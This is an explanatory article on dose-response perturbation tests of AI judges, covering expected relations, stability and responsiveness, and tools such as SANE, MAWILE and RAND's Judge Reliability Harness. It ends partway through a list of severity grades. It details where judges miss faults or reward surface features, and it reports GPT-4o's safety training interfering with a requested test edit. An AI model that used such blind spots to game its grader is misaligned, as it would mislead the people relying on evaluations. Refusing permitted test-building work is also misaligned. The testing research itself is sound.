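# Dose-response perturbation tests of AI judges

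## What a dose-response test of a judge measures

A dose-response perturbation test is an experiment on an AI judge, a language model that evaluates the output of other models. The tester takes a text of the kind the judge reads, changes one feature of it in measured steps, submits every version and records how the verdict changes. The name comes from pharmacology, where researchers give increasing amounts of a drug and plot the effect against the amount. For a judge, the plot shows whether the feature affects the verdict at all and, if the feature is a real fault, how large it has to be before the verdict changes.

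### Judges and their verdicts

A judge here includes the model, the prompt, the rubric (the written criteria for a good answer) and settings such as the sampling temperature. Changing any of them makes a different judge, and earlier test results may not apply to it. The *scoring criterion* is the quality that the judge is prompted to assess, such as faithfulness to a source.

Most judges are general-purpose models with an evaluation prompt. Reward models also evaluate answers, but developers train them on answers that people have compared, and they return a number, usually without an explanation. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that a prompted judge can serve many tasks because it receives its criteria when it is used, while a reward model's criteria depend on its training data.

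Verdicts take three forms. A judge can pass or fail an answer, usually on one criterion at a time. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, the judge checks 30 criteria for every case. For each one, it reads the clinical context, the answer and the criterion, then returns true or false with a short rationale. A judge can also give a score on a scale. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", so a reader can't tell from the score which of those qualities affected it. Finally, a judge can read two answers and pick the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie.

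Rubrics differ in the same way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgment, from analytic ones, which score each dimension separately, and atomic ones, which break quality down into yes-or-no propositions. A score can fall a point at a time as a text gets worse, but a yes-or-no verdict can change only once, so it doesn't show how much worse the text gets before or after that change.

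Developers use these verdicts at several stages. Benchmarks such as *ClinConsensus* use them to rank models. They also serve as rewards in training. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health prompts, using another model's rubric verdicts as the reward, and then used the same grading model to assess the result on 500 further prompts. If this grader missed a fault, training would not penalise it and the evaluation would not report it. Judges' verdicts also provide evidence for release decisions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, describes about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which an investigator model probes the model under study and a separate judge model scores the studied model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) also lists curating training data as a use.

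### What agreement with people leaves out

People usually check a judge by collecting human labels for a set of answers and counting how often the judge's verdicts match them. But the verdicts can match often for reasons that have little to do with the scoring criterion.

The simplest reason that high agreement with human labels can be misleading is that most of the labels may be the same. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), an evaluation of a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, compared five candidate judges with physicians who had marked rubric criteria as met or not met. A rule that always answers "met" agreed with the physicians' consensus on 85.2% of cases, more often than three of the five judges did, even though it caught none of the unmet criteria.

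Separate counts for the two kinds of case expose that rule, but they do not help when good answers differ from bad ones in several ways at once, as they normally do. If the better answers are also longer, a judge that checks facts and a judge that counts words will both agree with the labels. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) points out that labelled responses in training data vary along many dimensions together, so the labels do not show which difference decides them.

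*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested simple predictors that read only the surface form of the two answers on five public label sets. They reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. Random guessing would match about half, so the leak from surface form is small at the low end of that range and serious at the high end. Controlling a single feature does not necessarily remove the leak. In the benchmark RewardBench, the makers kept the preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones, so the rule "choose the shorter answer" was right on 59.7% of pairs.

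Human labels also have weaknesses. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), both people and AI judges shift towards answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct, so some of their agreement may be shared error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) objects that researchers adopted correlation with human judgment as their main test without asking which aspects of that judgment the correlation reflects. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) stresses that correlation also does not measure severity. If a judge took a point off every answer, its correlation with human scores would stay the same.

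In ad hoc red-teaming, testers look for inputs that make a system fail, guided by hunches and earlier finds rather than a fixed plan. Used on a judge, this produces a list of failures, such as a bad summary that got full marks, but neither a failure rate nor a measured size of change.

### Dose, response and the curve

Suppose a judge scores summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the article. A tester takes a faithful summary and prepares five versions with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 factual errors, such as a wrong date, a wrong name or a figure that does not appear in the article. The tester keeps the length, tone and layout of the versions as similar as possible.

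Inserting errors is the *perturbation*, a deliberate and controlled change to what the judge reads. The number of errors is the *dose*, and the five versions together form a *dose ladder*. The *response* at dose *d* is the change in the judge's verdict, s(*d*) − s(0), where s(*d*) is the score of the version with *d* errors. The tester repeats the exercise with many summaries, averages the responses at each dose and plots the averages against the dose to get the *dose-response curve*.

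Here are average scores for three imaginary judges:

| Errors inserted | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Judge A takes off half a point for a single error. Judge B gives almost full marks to a summary with two errors, but its scores drop steeply after that. Judge C gives every summary 4 out of 5. A test that compared only clean summaries with badly damaged ones would rate A and B about equal, since both take off roughly three points by the eighth error. But if the summaries B scores in practice rarely contain more than two errors, it is close to useless, and only testing intermediate numbers of errors reveals this.

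The same design works for other forms of verdict. For a pass-or-fail judge, the response is the rise in the share of summaries that fail. For a judge that compares answers, the tester pairs each damaged version with the clean one and records how often the judge picks the clean one. At dose zero the two texts are identical, so a judge that must choose should pick each about half the time.

A dose can be a count or another measure of severity, such as a proportion. *BabelJudge* (2026) gives several of its perturbations an adjustable severity, for example the fraction of sentences cut from the end of a response. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) studies judges that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. It uses the term "dose-response" for removing 30% and then 50% of the evidence. Two doses and a baseline can show that a larger cut has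 a larger effect, but they provide little information about where the effect begins.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

A tester who inserts errors expects the score to fall, but many other edits should leave it unchanged. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) named the two kinds of test. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the output, while a *directional test* makes one that should move the output in a stated direction. In its examples for models that classify text as positive or negative, changing a place name in a tweet to an airline should not alter the sentiment, and adding "You are lame." should not make it more positive. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a test suite for judges, has counterparts to both. It rewrites a response to plainly violate the rubric, which should flip the verdict, and changes blank lines and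 indentation, which should have no effect.

Whether a change is relevant depends on the scoring criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao give the example of extra detail, which should lower a score for concision but raise a score for coverage if it adds something important that was missing. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it is relevant. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* notes that a two-word change to a quantifier (the part of a claim that states how many cases it covers) can alter the correct verdict, while rewriting a paragraph may not.

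A tester can also vary a feature that should not affect the score. For example, the tester could add 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 bold headings to the same news summary, and the curve for faithfulness should stay flat. A full test therefore needs at least two curves for the same judge, one for a change that should lower the score and one for a change that should not affect it.

Two proportions condense the results. *Stability* is the share of irrelevant changes that leave the verdict unchanged. *Responsiveness* is the share of relevant changes that move the verdict as they should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* writes them as probabilities, where *J*(*x*) is the verdict on a text *x* and *Tx* is the text after an edit:

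- S = Pr[*J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*)], over edits that preserve the correct verdict
- R = Pr[*J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*)], over edits that change it

This R counts any movement. For a judge that gives scores, it should count only movements in the right direction, because a score that rises when errors are added is a failure. Responsiveness also varies with the dose. Judge B would have a low R at one error and a high R at eight, so a single figure pooled across all doses would not describe its responsiveness at either.

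### The judge that always answers "4 out of 5"

Judge C, which gives every summary a 4, shows why stability and responsiveness need to be read together. Its score never changes when a tester reformats a hundred summaries, so its stability is 1. It also gives the same answer on every repeat, and if people happen to give most summaries a 4, it will agree with them most of the time. But its score doesn't change when the tester inserts errors either, so its responsiveness is 0. A tester who ran only invariance tests would approve a judge that never uses what it reads. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* compares such a judge to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading.

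A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by lowering its score after any edit. Its responsiveness is then 1 and its stability 0, and directional tests alone would make it look excellent at detecting errors. The average of the two proportions is 0.5 for both judges, so it does not distinguish them.

The same paper proves that every combination of stability and responsiveness is possible, so evidence about one sets no logical limit on the other. The proof uses artificial judges that answer at random with chosen probabilities. The two may still go together in real models, but a tester cannot assume so without measuring. The paper's rule is to report a judge's responsiveness only alongside its stability, and to treat the responsiveness as uninterpretable if the stability falls below a floor fixed in advance.

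A loosely worded directional test can also pass the constant judge, which gives every text the same score. In an example from Ludwick and Hsiao, adding belittling remarks to a text should not lower its toxicity score, apart from a small allowance for noise. The constant judge meets that condition. To catch it, the tester has to require the score to change by some minimum amount.

### Where the methods come from

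Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, supplies the *expected relation*, a statement made in advance of how a change to the input should affect the output. Testers normally compare a program's output with the correct one, but often nobody knows the correct output, which they call the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) uses the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. Its answer is hard to check in a large network, but if travel works equally well in both directions, the path from *y* to *x* must be as long as the path from *x* to *y*. The program has a fault if the two lengths differ, though matching lengths may both be wrong. Similarly, nobody can say whether a judge should give a summary 3.8 or 4.1, but adding an error should not raise the score. CheckList, a tool introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues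 in 2020, brought the approach to language models. *METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023) provided general templates for large models, including one for outputs that should stay equal and one for outputs that should differ. A violation is less reliable evidence of a fault in language tasks than in the network example. In *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a manual check of 937 apparent violations found false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

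The ladder is modeled on experiments in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how sensation depends on a physical stimulus. In a classic experiment, a listener hears tones at a few fixed loudness levels, each repeated many times in random order, and reports whether there was a tone. The experimenter plots the share of "yes" answers against loudness. Trials with no tone matter as much as the others because they show how often the listener reports a tone that wasn't there. Test theory, the statistics behind educational and psychological tests, varies the questions instead, and models the chance of a correct answer as a function of the question's difficulty and the candidate's ability. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a model from this family to AI judges. Both fields fit a smooth curve to the observed points, and psychophysicists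 use the curve to find a *threshold*, the dose at which the response reaches a preset level.

Dose-response tests borrow from counterfactual editing the practice of changing a single feature. An editor writes a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of a text meant to differ in only one respect, so that a consistent difference between the verdicts has one candidate cause. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* groups this practice with contrast sets (groups of minimally different test items) and counterfactual training data, as part of a line of research on benchmarks that models could solve without doing the task. The paper's own edits alter scientific claims. In the sentence "the method may improve performance in this basin", changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim, while removing "may" makes the claim about the same basin firmer. Such edits are harder to keep separate than they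 look, and in the paper's introduction the version about all basins also omits "may".

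## Stating in advance how the judge's score should move

Before making any edits, the tester writes down how each one should affect the judge's score. These statements are the expected relations, and a test result can contradict them. They must come first because most score changes are easy to explain afterwards. If a judge takes half a point off a reworded summary, the tester could call it a failure or decide that the new wording was clumsier and deserved less.

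The tester starts from the scoring criterion, lists changes that should affect the score and changes that should not, and makes a prediction for each.

### Forms of expected relation

*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines metamorphic relations over a sequence of inputs and their outputs, so one relation can cover a whole dose ladder as well as a pair of texts.

Let *s*(*x*) be the score of the original text, *s*(*x′*) the score after an edit and ε a tolerance for noise. For judges that give scores, most relations have one of these forms:

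- Equality within a tolerance, |*s*(*x′*) − *s*(*x*)| ≤ ε, for edits that should make no difference.
- No drop beyond a noise margin, *s*(*x′*) ≥ *s*(*x*) − ε, for edits that should raise the score or leave it alone.
- A minimum drop, *s*(*x′*) ≤ *s*(*x*) − δ, where δ is the smallest penalty that the tester would accept for the fault.
- Ordering across a ladder, *s*(*d*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ *s*(*d*ᵢ) + ε, where each dose *d*ᵢ₊₁ contains more of the fault than the one before.

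Relations like these are common in tests of language models. In one sentiment test, Ribeiro and colleagues added compliments to tweets about airlines and counted a failure if the sentiment score fell by more than 0.1. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from earlier research. In the most common type, the output should stay the same, but the collection also includes relations with a series of steps. For example, adding positive sentences one after another should make a text gradually more positive.

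An ordering relation is easy to satisfy. All three of the imaginary judges described earlier satisfy it, even Judge C, which always gives the same score. Requiring a minimum drop separates Judge A from the other two. If one error should lower the score by at least 0.3 points, A passes with a drop of 0.5, while B and C fail because their scores don't drop.

Tolerances in an ordering relation can also add up. With ε = 0.2 and five versions, the score could rise by 0.2 at each of the four steps, and the worst summary would then score 0.8 points above the clean one without any two neighbouring versions violating the relation. The tester can detect this by also comparing every version with the clean one.

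A single pass-or-fail verdict either changes or doesn't, so the tester sets a tolerance for the whole batch, for example by allowing at most 3% of verdicts to change after reformatting. When a judge compares two answers and one is much better, slightly damaging the better one should not reverse the preference. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses directional tests only for judges that assess one answer at a time. A tester can avoid this problem by pairing the damaged answer with its own clean version. *MAWILE* also excludes answers that already have the lowest score, since their scores cannot fall.

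### Choosing the tolerance

Tightening a tolerance catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) proves this for scientific software and concludes that engineering cannot remove the trade-off. The right balance depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), the testers sorted deviations into minor, small, moderate and large, and counted only the last two as violations. They recommend that domain experts set the boundary, and set it more strictly where safety is at stake.

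Noise in the judge's scores sets a lower limit on the tolerance ε. To measure the noise, the tester has the judge score the same unchanged texts twice and records how far the two scores differ. If 95% of the differences are 0.3 points or less, then with ε = 0.3 the scores will violate an equality relation about 5% of the time from noise alone. The smallest fault that matters sets an upper limit. Judge A takes off 0.5 points for one factual error, so with ε = 0.5 a change of headings could lower a summary's score as much as a factual error does and still pass the invariance test. If the noise exceeds the upper limit, the tester can reduce the noise by averaging scores over several runs.

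The noise can be large even when a benchmark's overall result looks steady. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the judge of Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models, on the same prompts and answers. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of prompts. An invariance test with no tolerance would have counted all those changes as failures.

Another way to set a cutoff is to inspect apparent violations by hand. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni used a similarity score from another model to decide whether two free-text answers meant the same thing. They tried a cutoff of 0.6, read the resulting violations and chose new cutoffs that kept 75% of the genuine ones. The new cutoffs were 0.8 for relations that require equal answers and 0.4 for relations that require different ones.

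Invariance tests and directional tests also need compatible tolerances. In a worked example, Hassell and colleagues counted a score on a ten-point scale as unchanged if it moved by no more than one point, but they counted any decrease as a detected fault. Suppose a judge ignored the text and moved its score up a point, down a point or not at all, with equal probability. It would never fail an invariance test, and it would appear to detect a third of the damaged answers. A drop should therefore count as a detection only if it is larger than the invariance tolerance, ε.

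### One edit, several criteria

Whether an edit is relevant depends on the criterion, so Chen and colleagues write the correct verdict as *y*\*(*x*, *c*), where *x* is the text and *c* the criterion. An edit *T* is irrelevant if *y*\*(*Tx*, *c*) = *y*\*(*x*, *c*) for every text in the intended domain, and relevant if the two verdicts differ for every such text. For example, making a text more formal is irrelevant when the criterion is whether claims match their evidence, but relevant when the criterion is tone.

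The table applies the same reasoning to a news summary. Each cell gives the expected movement of the score.

| Edit | Faithfulness | Concision | Coverage | Professionalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a correct, important detail that was missing | Same | Lower | Higher | Same |
| Scatter extra spaces and tabs | Same | Same | Same | Lower |
| Replace a date with a wrong one | Lower | Same | Depends on the rubric | Same |

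It is unclear how the wrong date should affect the coverage score. The score should not change if the rubric counts the topics a summary mentions, but it should fall if the rubric counts facts reported correctly. The tester has to decide which reading applies or leave the relation out. Otherwise, a violation would show only that the tester and the judge read the rubric differently.

The same problem affects tests of length. In the worked example from Hassell and colleagues, the rubric rewarded depth, so a longer answer might have deserved a higher score. Their planning software therefore left changes of length out of the invariance tests.

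### Fixed lists of edits

The simplest approach is to write one list of edits, with the expected effect of each on the score, and use it for every judge. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, drew up 22 ways of damaging an answer, covering long-form writing, facts, instruction following and reasoning. To damage the facts, for example, they swapped names, altered numbers, negated statements or removed something the answer needed. GPT-4 Turbo made the edits and 17 graduate students checked them. The resulting benchmark, FBI, contains 2,400 edited answers. In 516 of them, the edit is harmless and should not lower the score. The other edits should lower it by some amount.

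Because each edit belongs to a named category, the results show where a judge is weak. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to give only a score, missed 19% of calculation errors, but it missed 90% of errors in chronology and 94% of removed facts. With a prompt that asked for an explanation and a score, 54% of factual errors and 71% of harmless edits left the score unchanged. Adding a rubric raised these shares to 73% and 96%, so the judge became more stable on harmless edits but less responsive to errors. This may be partly because the rubric prompts used a three-point scale, on which a small loss of quality may not show. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that a five-point scale helped slightly.

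The *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool from the RAND Corporation, automates the editing but keeps to a fixed list of tests. RAND's *Reliability Tests*, the documentation for the tool, gives the relation behind each test. Besides the rubric violations and layout changes mentioned earlier, the list includes paraphrases, longer and shorter versions, and exact repeats, none of which should change the verdict. The tool can also write new answers aimed at each level of a scoring scale and edit transcripts of agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps.

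A fixed list is easy to reuse and makes results for different judges easy to compare, but some of its relations will not suit the criterion. RAND applied the length tests to PERSUADE, a set of school essays graded from 1 to 6. Under the expected relation, an essay keeps its grade when explanation is added, but a teacher grading the quality of the argument might reasonably give the longer essay a higher grade.

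Another difficulty is that the tool checks whether the judge's score matches a target label, not whether the score has moved. A judge that graded every essay one point too low, before and after an edit, would fail every invariance test even though its scores never changed. On PERSUADE, the scores of four judges matched the target for an average of 37.5% of unchanged essays, and for 35%, 52.5% and 40% after three changes of layout. These figures are no evidence that layout affected the judges, although RAND's paper concludes that formatting causes larger drops in reliability than rewording does. The evidence of an effect is better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and responses, where the match was 68% for unchanged texts and between 50% and 62% after changes of layout. However, each of these tests started from only ten texts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

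### Relations written for each judge

Ludwick and Hsiao replaced the fixed list with a system called SANE, which writes new relations for every judge. SANE gives a language model (Claude Opus 5 in their experiment) the judge's specification and implementation, along with some sample texts. The model identifies abilities that the judge needs and writes *recipes*, each pairing an edit with an expected relation. It then applies each recipe to real texts to produce test cases.

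Six general requirements guide the recipes. They include monotonicity (more of a quality should not lower its score), repeatability (the same input should get the same score) and dynamic range (the judge should use enough of its scale). The toxicity test with belittling remarks, mentioned earlier, came from one of these recipes. SANE had identified the ability to recognise insults without swear words, so it took a neutral summary of a neighbourhood energy programme and added a sentence comparing a residents' association to a daycare room.

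A violation counts against the judge only if the test itself is sound. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) raised this problem for ordinary software, where a violation can mean either that the program has a fault or that the relation does not fit the test data. SANE checks three conditions:

- Alignment (*A*): the recipe and its relation fit the scoring criterion. A recipe that predicted a higher concision score after adding detail would fail here.
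- Realisation (*Z*): the edited text contains the change that the recipe describes.
- Applicability (*I*): the relation is true of this particular pair of texts. Suppose a recipe replaces one date with another and predicts lower faithfulness. If the original date was wrong and the new one happens to be right, the edit follows the recipe but the prediction is false.

A test case is valid only if it meets all three conditions, so the probability of a valid case *J* follows the chain rule:

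Pr(*J*) = Pr(*A*) × Pr(*Z* | *A*) × Pr(*I* | *A*, *Z*)

The vertical bar means "given", so Pr(*Z* | *A*) is the share of cases containing the right edit among those whose recipe fits the criterion. For SANE the factors were 0.812, 0.708 and 0.987, for a product of 0.568. For the Judge Reliability Harness they were 0.714, 0.860 and 0.986, for a product of 0.606. The two tools produced valid cases at about the same rate, but SANE's recipes fitted the criterion more often, while the Harness's simpler edits were easier to carry out.

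Ludwick and Hsiao compared the tools on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity, using the same 1,200 source texts and the same model to write the tests. They called each recipe and ten of its cases a *family*, and counted a family as validated if at least six cases met all three conditions.

| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairings of a judge with a recipe | 133 | 35 |
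| Pairings in which the recipe fits the criterion | 108 | 25 |
| Distinct recipes among those pairings | 108 | 7 |
| Validated families | 77 | 21 |
| Validated families that found a fault | 31 | 10 |

The paper's headline comparison of 108 recipes for SANE against seven for the Harness overstates the gap in use, because the Harness applies each recipe to several judges. Counting pairings of recipe and judge is fairer, and gives 108 against 25. SANE's lead also shrinks under a stricter rule that requires ten valid cases out of ten from each family. SANE then has 22 validated families to the Harness's 14, and eight families that find a fault to the Harness's seven. SANE's clearest advantage is that it found faults in all five judges, while the Harness found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity.

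The counts of faults are less reliable than the counts of families. SANE ran each judge once per text, and a single violation was enough to count a whole family as having found a fault. If noise alone pushed the score beyond the tolerance ε in 5% of cases, a family of ten sound cases would show at least one false violation 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Ludwick and Hsiao do not report ε, so readers cannot tell how many of the faults could be noise.

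They also checked the tests against human labels. They ran 11 models as faithfulness judges and ranked them by the share of expected relations that each satisfied. They then ranked the same models by how well their scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a set labelled by people. The rank correlation with the FaithBench ranking was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the Harness, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

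This is good evidence that SANE's faithfulness tests measure something relevant. It is weaker evidence that tailored relations made the difference, because SANE had 165 valid cases and the Harness only 55. Fewer tests give noisier pass rates, and most of the models had similarly high pass rates on the Harness. A comparison with equal numbers of cases would show whether the tailoring or the number of cases explains the difference. Ludwick and Hsiao ran the comparison only for faithfulness, so it does not support SANE's tests of the other four criteria.

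### Editing the prompt and the rubric

FBI, the Harness and SANE all edit the text that the judge assesses. MAWILE, a tool from Megagon Labs, can also edit the judge's prompt, its rubric and the request that the text answers. A judge with a reworded prompt is strictly a different judge, but its verdicts should stay the same if the prompt's meaning does. Editing the request allows a different kind of directional test, in which the tester adds a requirement to the request and leaves the answer unchanged. The answer no longer meets the whole request, so its score should fall.

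MAWILE first runs the judge several times on each unchanged item and takes the average score, or the most common verdict, as the baseline. A planning model then proposes edits from a catalogue of 16 edits that should not change the score and seven that should lower it. The user can change this selection. Simple rules produce some edits, such as swapping the order of two answers, and a language model writes the others. A separate model rejects edits that do not match their descriptions, and the judge reads the rest.

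Hassell and colleagues tested three judges on three datasets. The judges scored MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10, compared pairs of answers to web-search tasks from Search Arena, and gave pass-or-fail verdicts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers ran every test twice, first with edits written by Qwen 3.8 Max and then with edits written by Kimi K3. *Repeat flips* are disagreements between runs on unchanged items. *Invariant flips* are verdicts that change after an edit that should not matter, so their rate is one minus the stability. *Detected degradations* are drops after a damaging edit, and their rate is the responsiveness. Each cell gives the percentage with Qwen's edits first, then with Kimi's.

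| Data | Judge | Repeat flips | Invariant flips | Detected degradations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.3 / 3.2 | 6.0 / 5.7 | 62.9 / 65.4 |
| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.3 / 4.0 | 11.7 / 12.2 | 65.4 / 68.9 |
| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 0.5 / 0.1 | 2.8 / 2.4 | 47.4 / 53.0 |
| Search Arena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.3 / 5.2 | 10.5 / 10.5 | – |
| Search Arena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.6 / 2.6 | 8.6 / 8.1 | – |
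| Search Arena | Gemma 3 4B | 0.3 / 0.4 | 16.0 / 13.8 | – |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 41.1 / 54.9 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 48.6 / 67.6 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 0.7 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 3.6 | 10.0 / 9.2 |

The results for Gemma, the smallest of the three models, show why a tester needs all three columns. On MT-Bench it had the fewest flips of either kind but detected the least damage. On Search Arena it almost never changed its verdict when given the same pair again, but it did so in about one case in seven after an edit that should not have mattered. On GSM8K it judged at least 90% of the original answers correctly but caught only about a tenth of the damaged ones.

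A total across relations can hide large differences between them. In the worked example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 250 MT-Bench items. Reordering the parts of the rubric changed 15.9% of its verdicts, compared with 4.0% when the prompt was repeated unchanged, and one item's score fell from 9.5 to 2.0. The judge never lowered its score when an edit broke the required format, but it often did when the request gained a requirement that the answer did not meet. Missing the format errors is a fault only if the rubric includes format among its criteria; otherwise, the expected relation was wrong.

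### When models write and check the tests

In SANE and MAWILE, language models propose the relations, make the edits and check the results, which leaves the tests open to the objection that they are circular. Chen and colleagues point out that whether an edit should change the verdict is a claim about the correct verdict, which nobody can determine from the text alone. If a model decides it, the experiment only compares one model's judgment with another's. In their own study, human annotators decided the direction of each edit, with a required agreement of at least 0.75, and the models that wrote, checked and judged the texts came from three separate families.

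SANE's validation has no human step. GPT-5.2 makes three predictions for each question, and the majority decides. This reduces random errors. If each prediction were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But all three predictions come from the same model, so an error in how it interprets a criterion will probably appear in all three. The applicability check passed about 99% of the cases that reached it, which could mean that the cases were good or that GPT-5.2 passed cases it should have rejected. Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that human annotation would give an independent estimate of these errors. Their comparison with FaithBench provides some evidence that the relations are mostly right, because the tests ranked 11 judges in nearly the same order as human labels did, which would be unlikely if most of the relations were wrong.

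A model that checks edits can also make the tests too easy. If it misses a subtle contradiction, it may reject the case as a failed edit. The remaining cases then contain mostly obvious faults, so the judge looks more responsive than it is.

RAND's experience suggests that the need for human checking varies with the task. Its reviewers accepted the edits to short responses and essays without changes, but had to correct 14 of the 16 agent transcripts that GPT-4o was supposed to make worse, mainly because the model's safety training interfered with the edits.

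In MAWILE's results, switching from Qwen to Kimi changed the rate of invariant flips by 0.5 percentage points on average, but the rate of detected degradations by 7.5 points. The largest shift was 19 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on GSM8K. An instruction such as "introduce an error" does not fix the dose, because it can produce anything from a one-digit slip to an absurd conclusion, whereas a harmless edit has little room to vary.

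The three judges came in the same order on Kimi's edits as on Qwen's, so the tests can still support a comparison if every judge is given the same edits. Comparing results from different sets of edits is riskier. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected a larger share of degradations than GPT-5.6 Luna in both sets, but comparing Luna's 54.9% on Kimi's set with DeepSeek's 48.6% on Qwen's would suggest that Luna was the better judge.

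People can make such tests less circular without doing all the work themselves. SANE's 133 candidate recipes would have produced 1,330 cases, and a person can review the recipes far more quickly than the cases. That review would cover alignment, where a single mistake affects every case in a family. It would not show whether the edits were sound, so a person would still need to read a sample of the edited texts.

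## Building the doses and the test items

An expected relation for a dose ladder predicts how the score should move as the dose rises, so the tester needs a unit for the dose. Results are easier to use when the unit is a count of specific errors than when it is a severity grade. If a judge misses one wrong date but catches two, a developer can compare that with the mistakes a summariser makes. If it misses faults "below grade 3", the developer first has to learn what grade 3 looks like and whether different people would assign it to the same texts.

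### Units of dose

The simplest unit of dose is the number of errors. Counting treats all errors as interchangeable, but a judge may detect some types more easily than others. The GPT-4 Turbo judge tested by Doddapaneni and colleagues missed chronology errors far more often than calculation errors. If one version contains a chronology error and the next adds a calculation error, detection could rise only because the second error is easier to catch.

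A count of errors is more informative if the errors are similar in kind, size and position. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) kept them similar in written solutions to mathematics problems. Each wrong number was the right number shifted by one or two, with two digits swapped, or with one digit changed. An error in the working always fell between 40% and 70% of the way through, so a judge could not find it by checking only the first or last step.

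The same study shows the difference between an error and an edit. To make a wrong final answer agree with the working, the researchers replaced the correct value everywhere it appeared. That can take several edits, but the reader sees one wrong answer, so the dose is one error.

A count also ignores length. Two errors are a larger dose in a 50-word summary than in a 500-word report. The tester can instead count errors per hundred words, or corrupt each claim with a fixed probability, which is easy to automate for texts of different lengths. With a fixed probability, the actual dose can differ from the intended one. If each text contains 20 claims and each claim has a 10% chance of corruption, texts will average two errors, but 12% will have none (0.9²⁰) and 13% will have four or more. The tester should record the actual number of errors in each text and use that as the dose, because otherwise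 the judge will appear to miss errors in texts that have none.

The dose also has to apply to the text that the judge scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) corrupted the evidence given to fact-checking models and had other models score the quality of their reasoning out of 25. With misleading edits at the 70% level, a Llama model's accuracy on English claims fell from 80% to 17%, but the judge's score for its reasoning fell only from 19 to 15.5. This only weakly suggests that the judge is insensitive, because the dose was applied to the evidence and not to the reasoning. A model misled by false evidence can still reason soundly from it, so it is unknown how much worse the reasoning became.

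A nested list of requirements lets the tester put answers in order of quality without measuring each fault. The tester writes, say, six requirements for a good answer. The lowest version meets one of them, the next meets that one and another, and so on up to six. Each version meets every requirement that the one below it meets, so the order is right however much each requirement matters. Without nesting, an answer that meets three minor requirements might be worse than one that meets two important ones.

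For an irrelevant feature such as length, the dose can be the number of words added. The tester has to choose between absolute and relative amounts, because 100 extra words double a 100-word answer but lengthen a 1,000-word answer by only 10%. Doses set as multiples of the original length (1, 1.5, 2 and 3 times) are easier to compare across texts.

### Severity grades

A wrong middle name and an invented court case each count as one error, but they are not equally serious. A tester can have people grade how serious each fault is and use that grade as the dose.

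Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, graded the answers of 21 openly downloadable models to factual questions. The scale runs from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, which makes nine grades. The whole-number grades are:

- 0: correct and complete.
- 1: a detail is wrong, such as a middle name, but the answer is essentially right.
- 2: a claim that a typical reader would rely on is wrong, such as the year of a major event.
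- 3: the answer is built around a wrong central claim.
- 4: much of the answer is invented, such as a court case that never happened, and it gives no sign of uncertainty.

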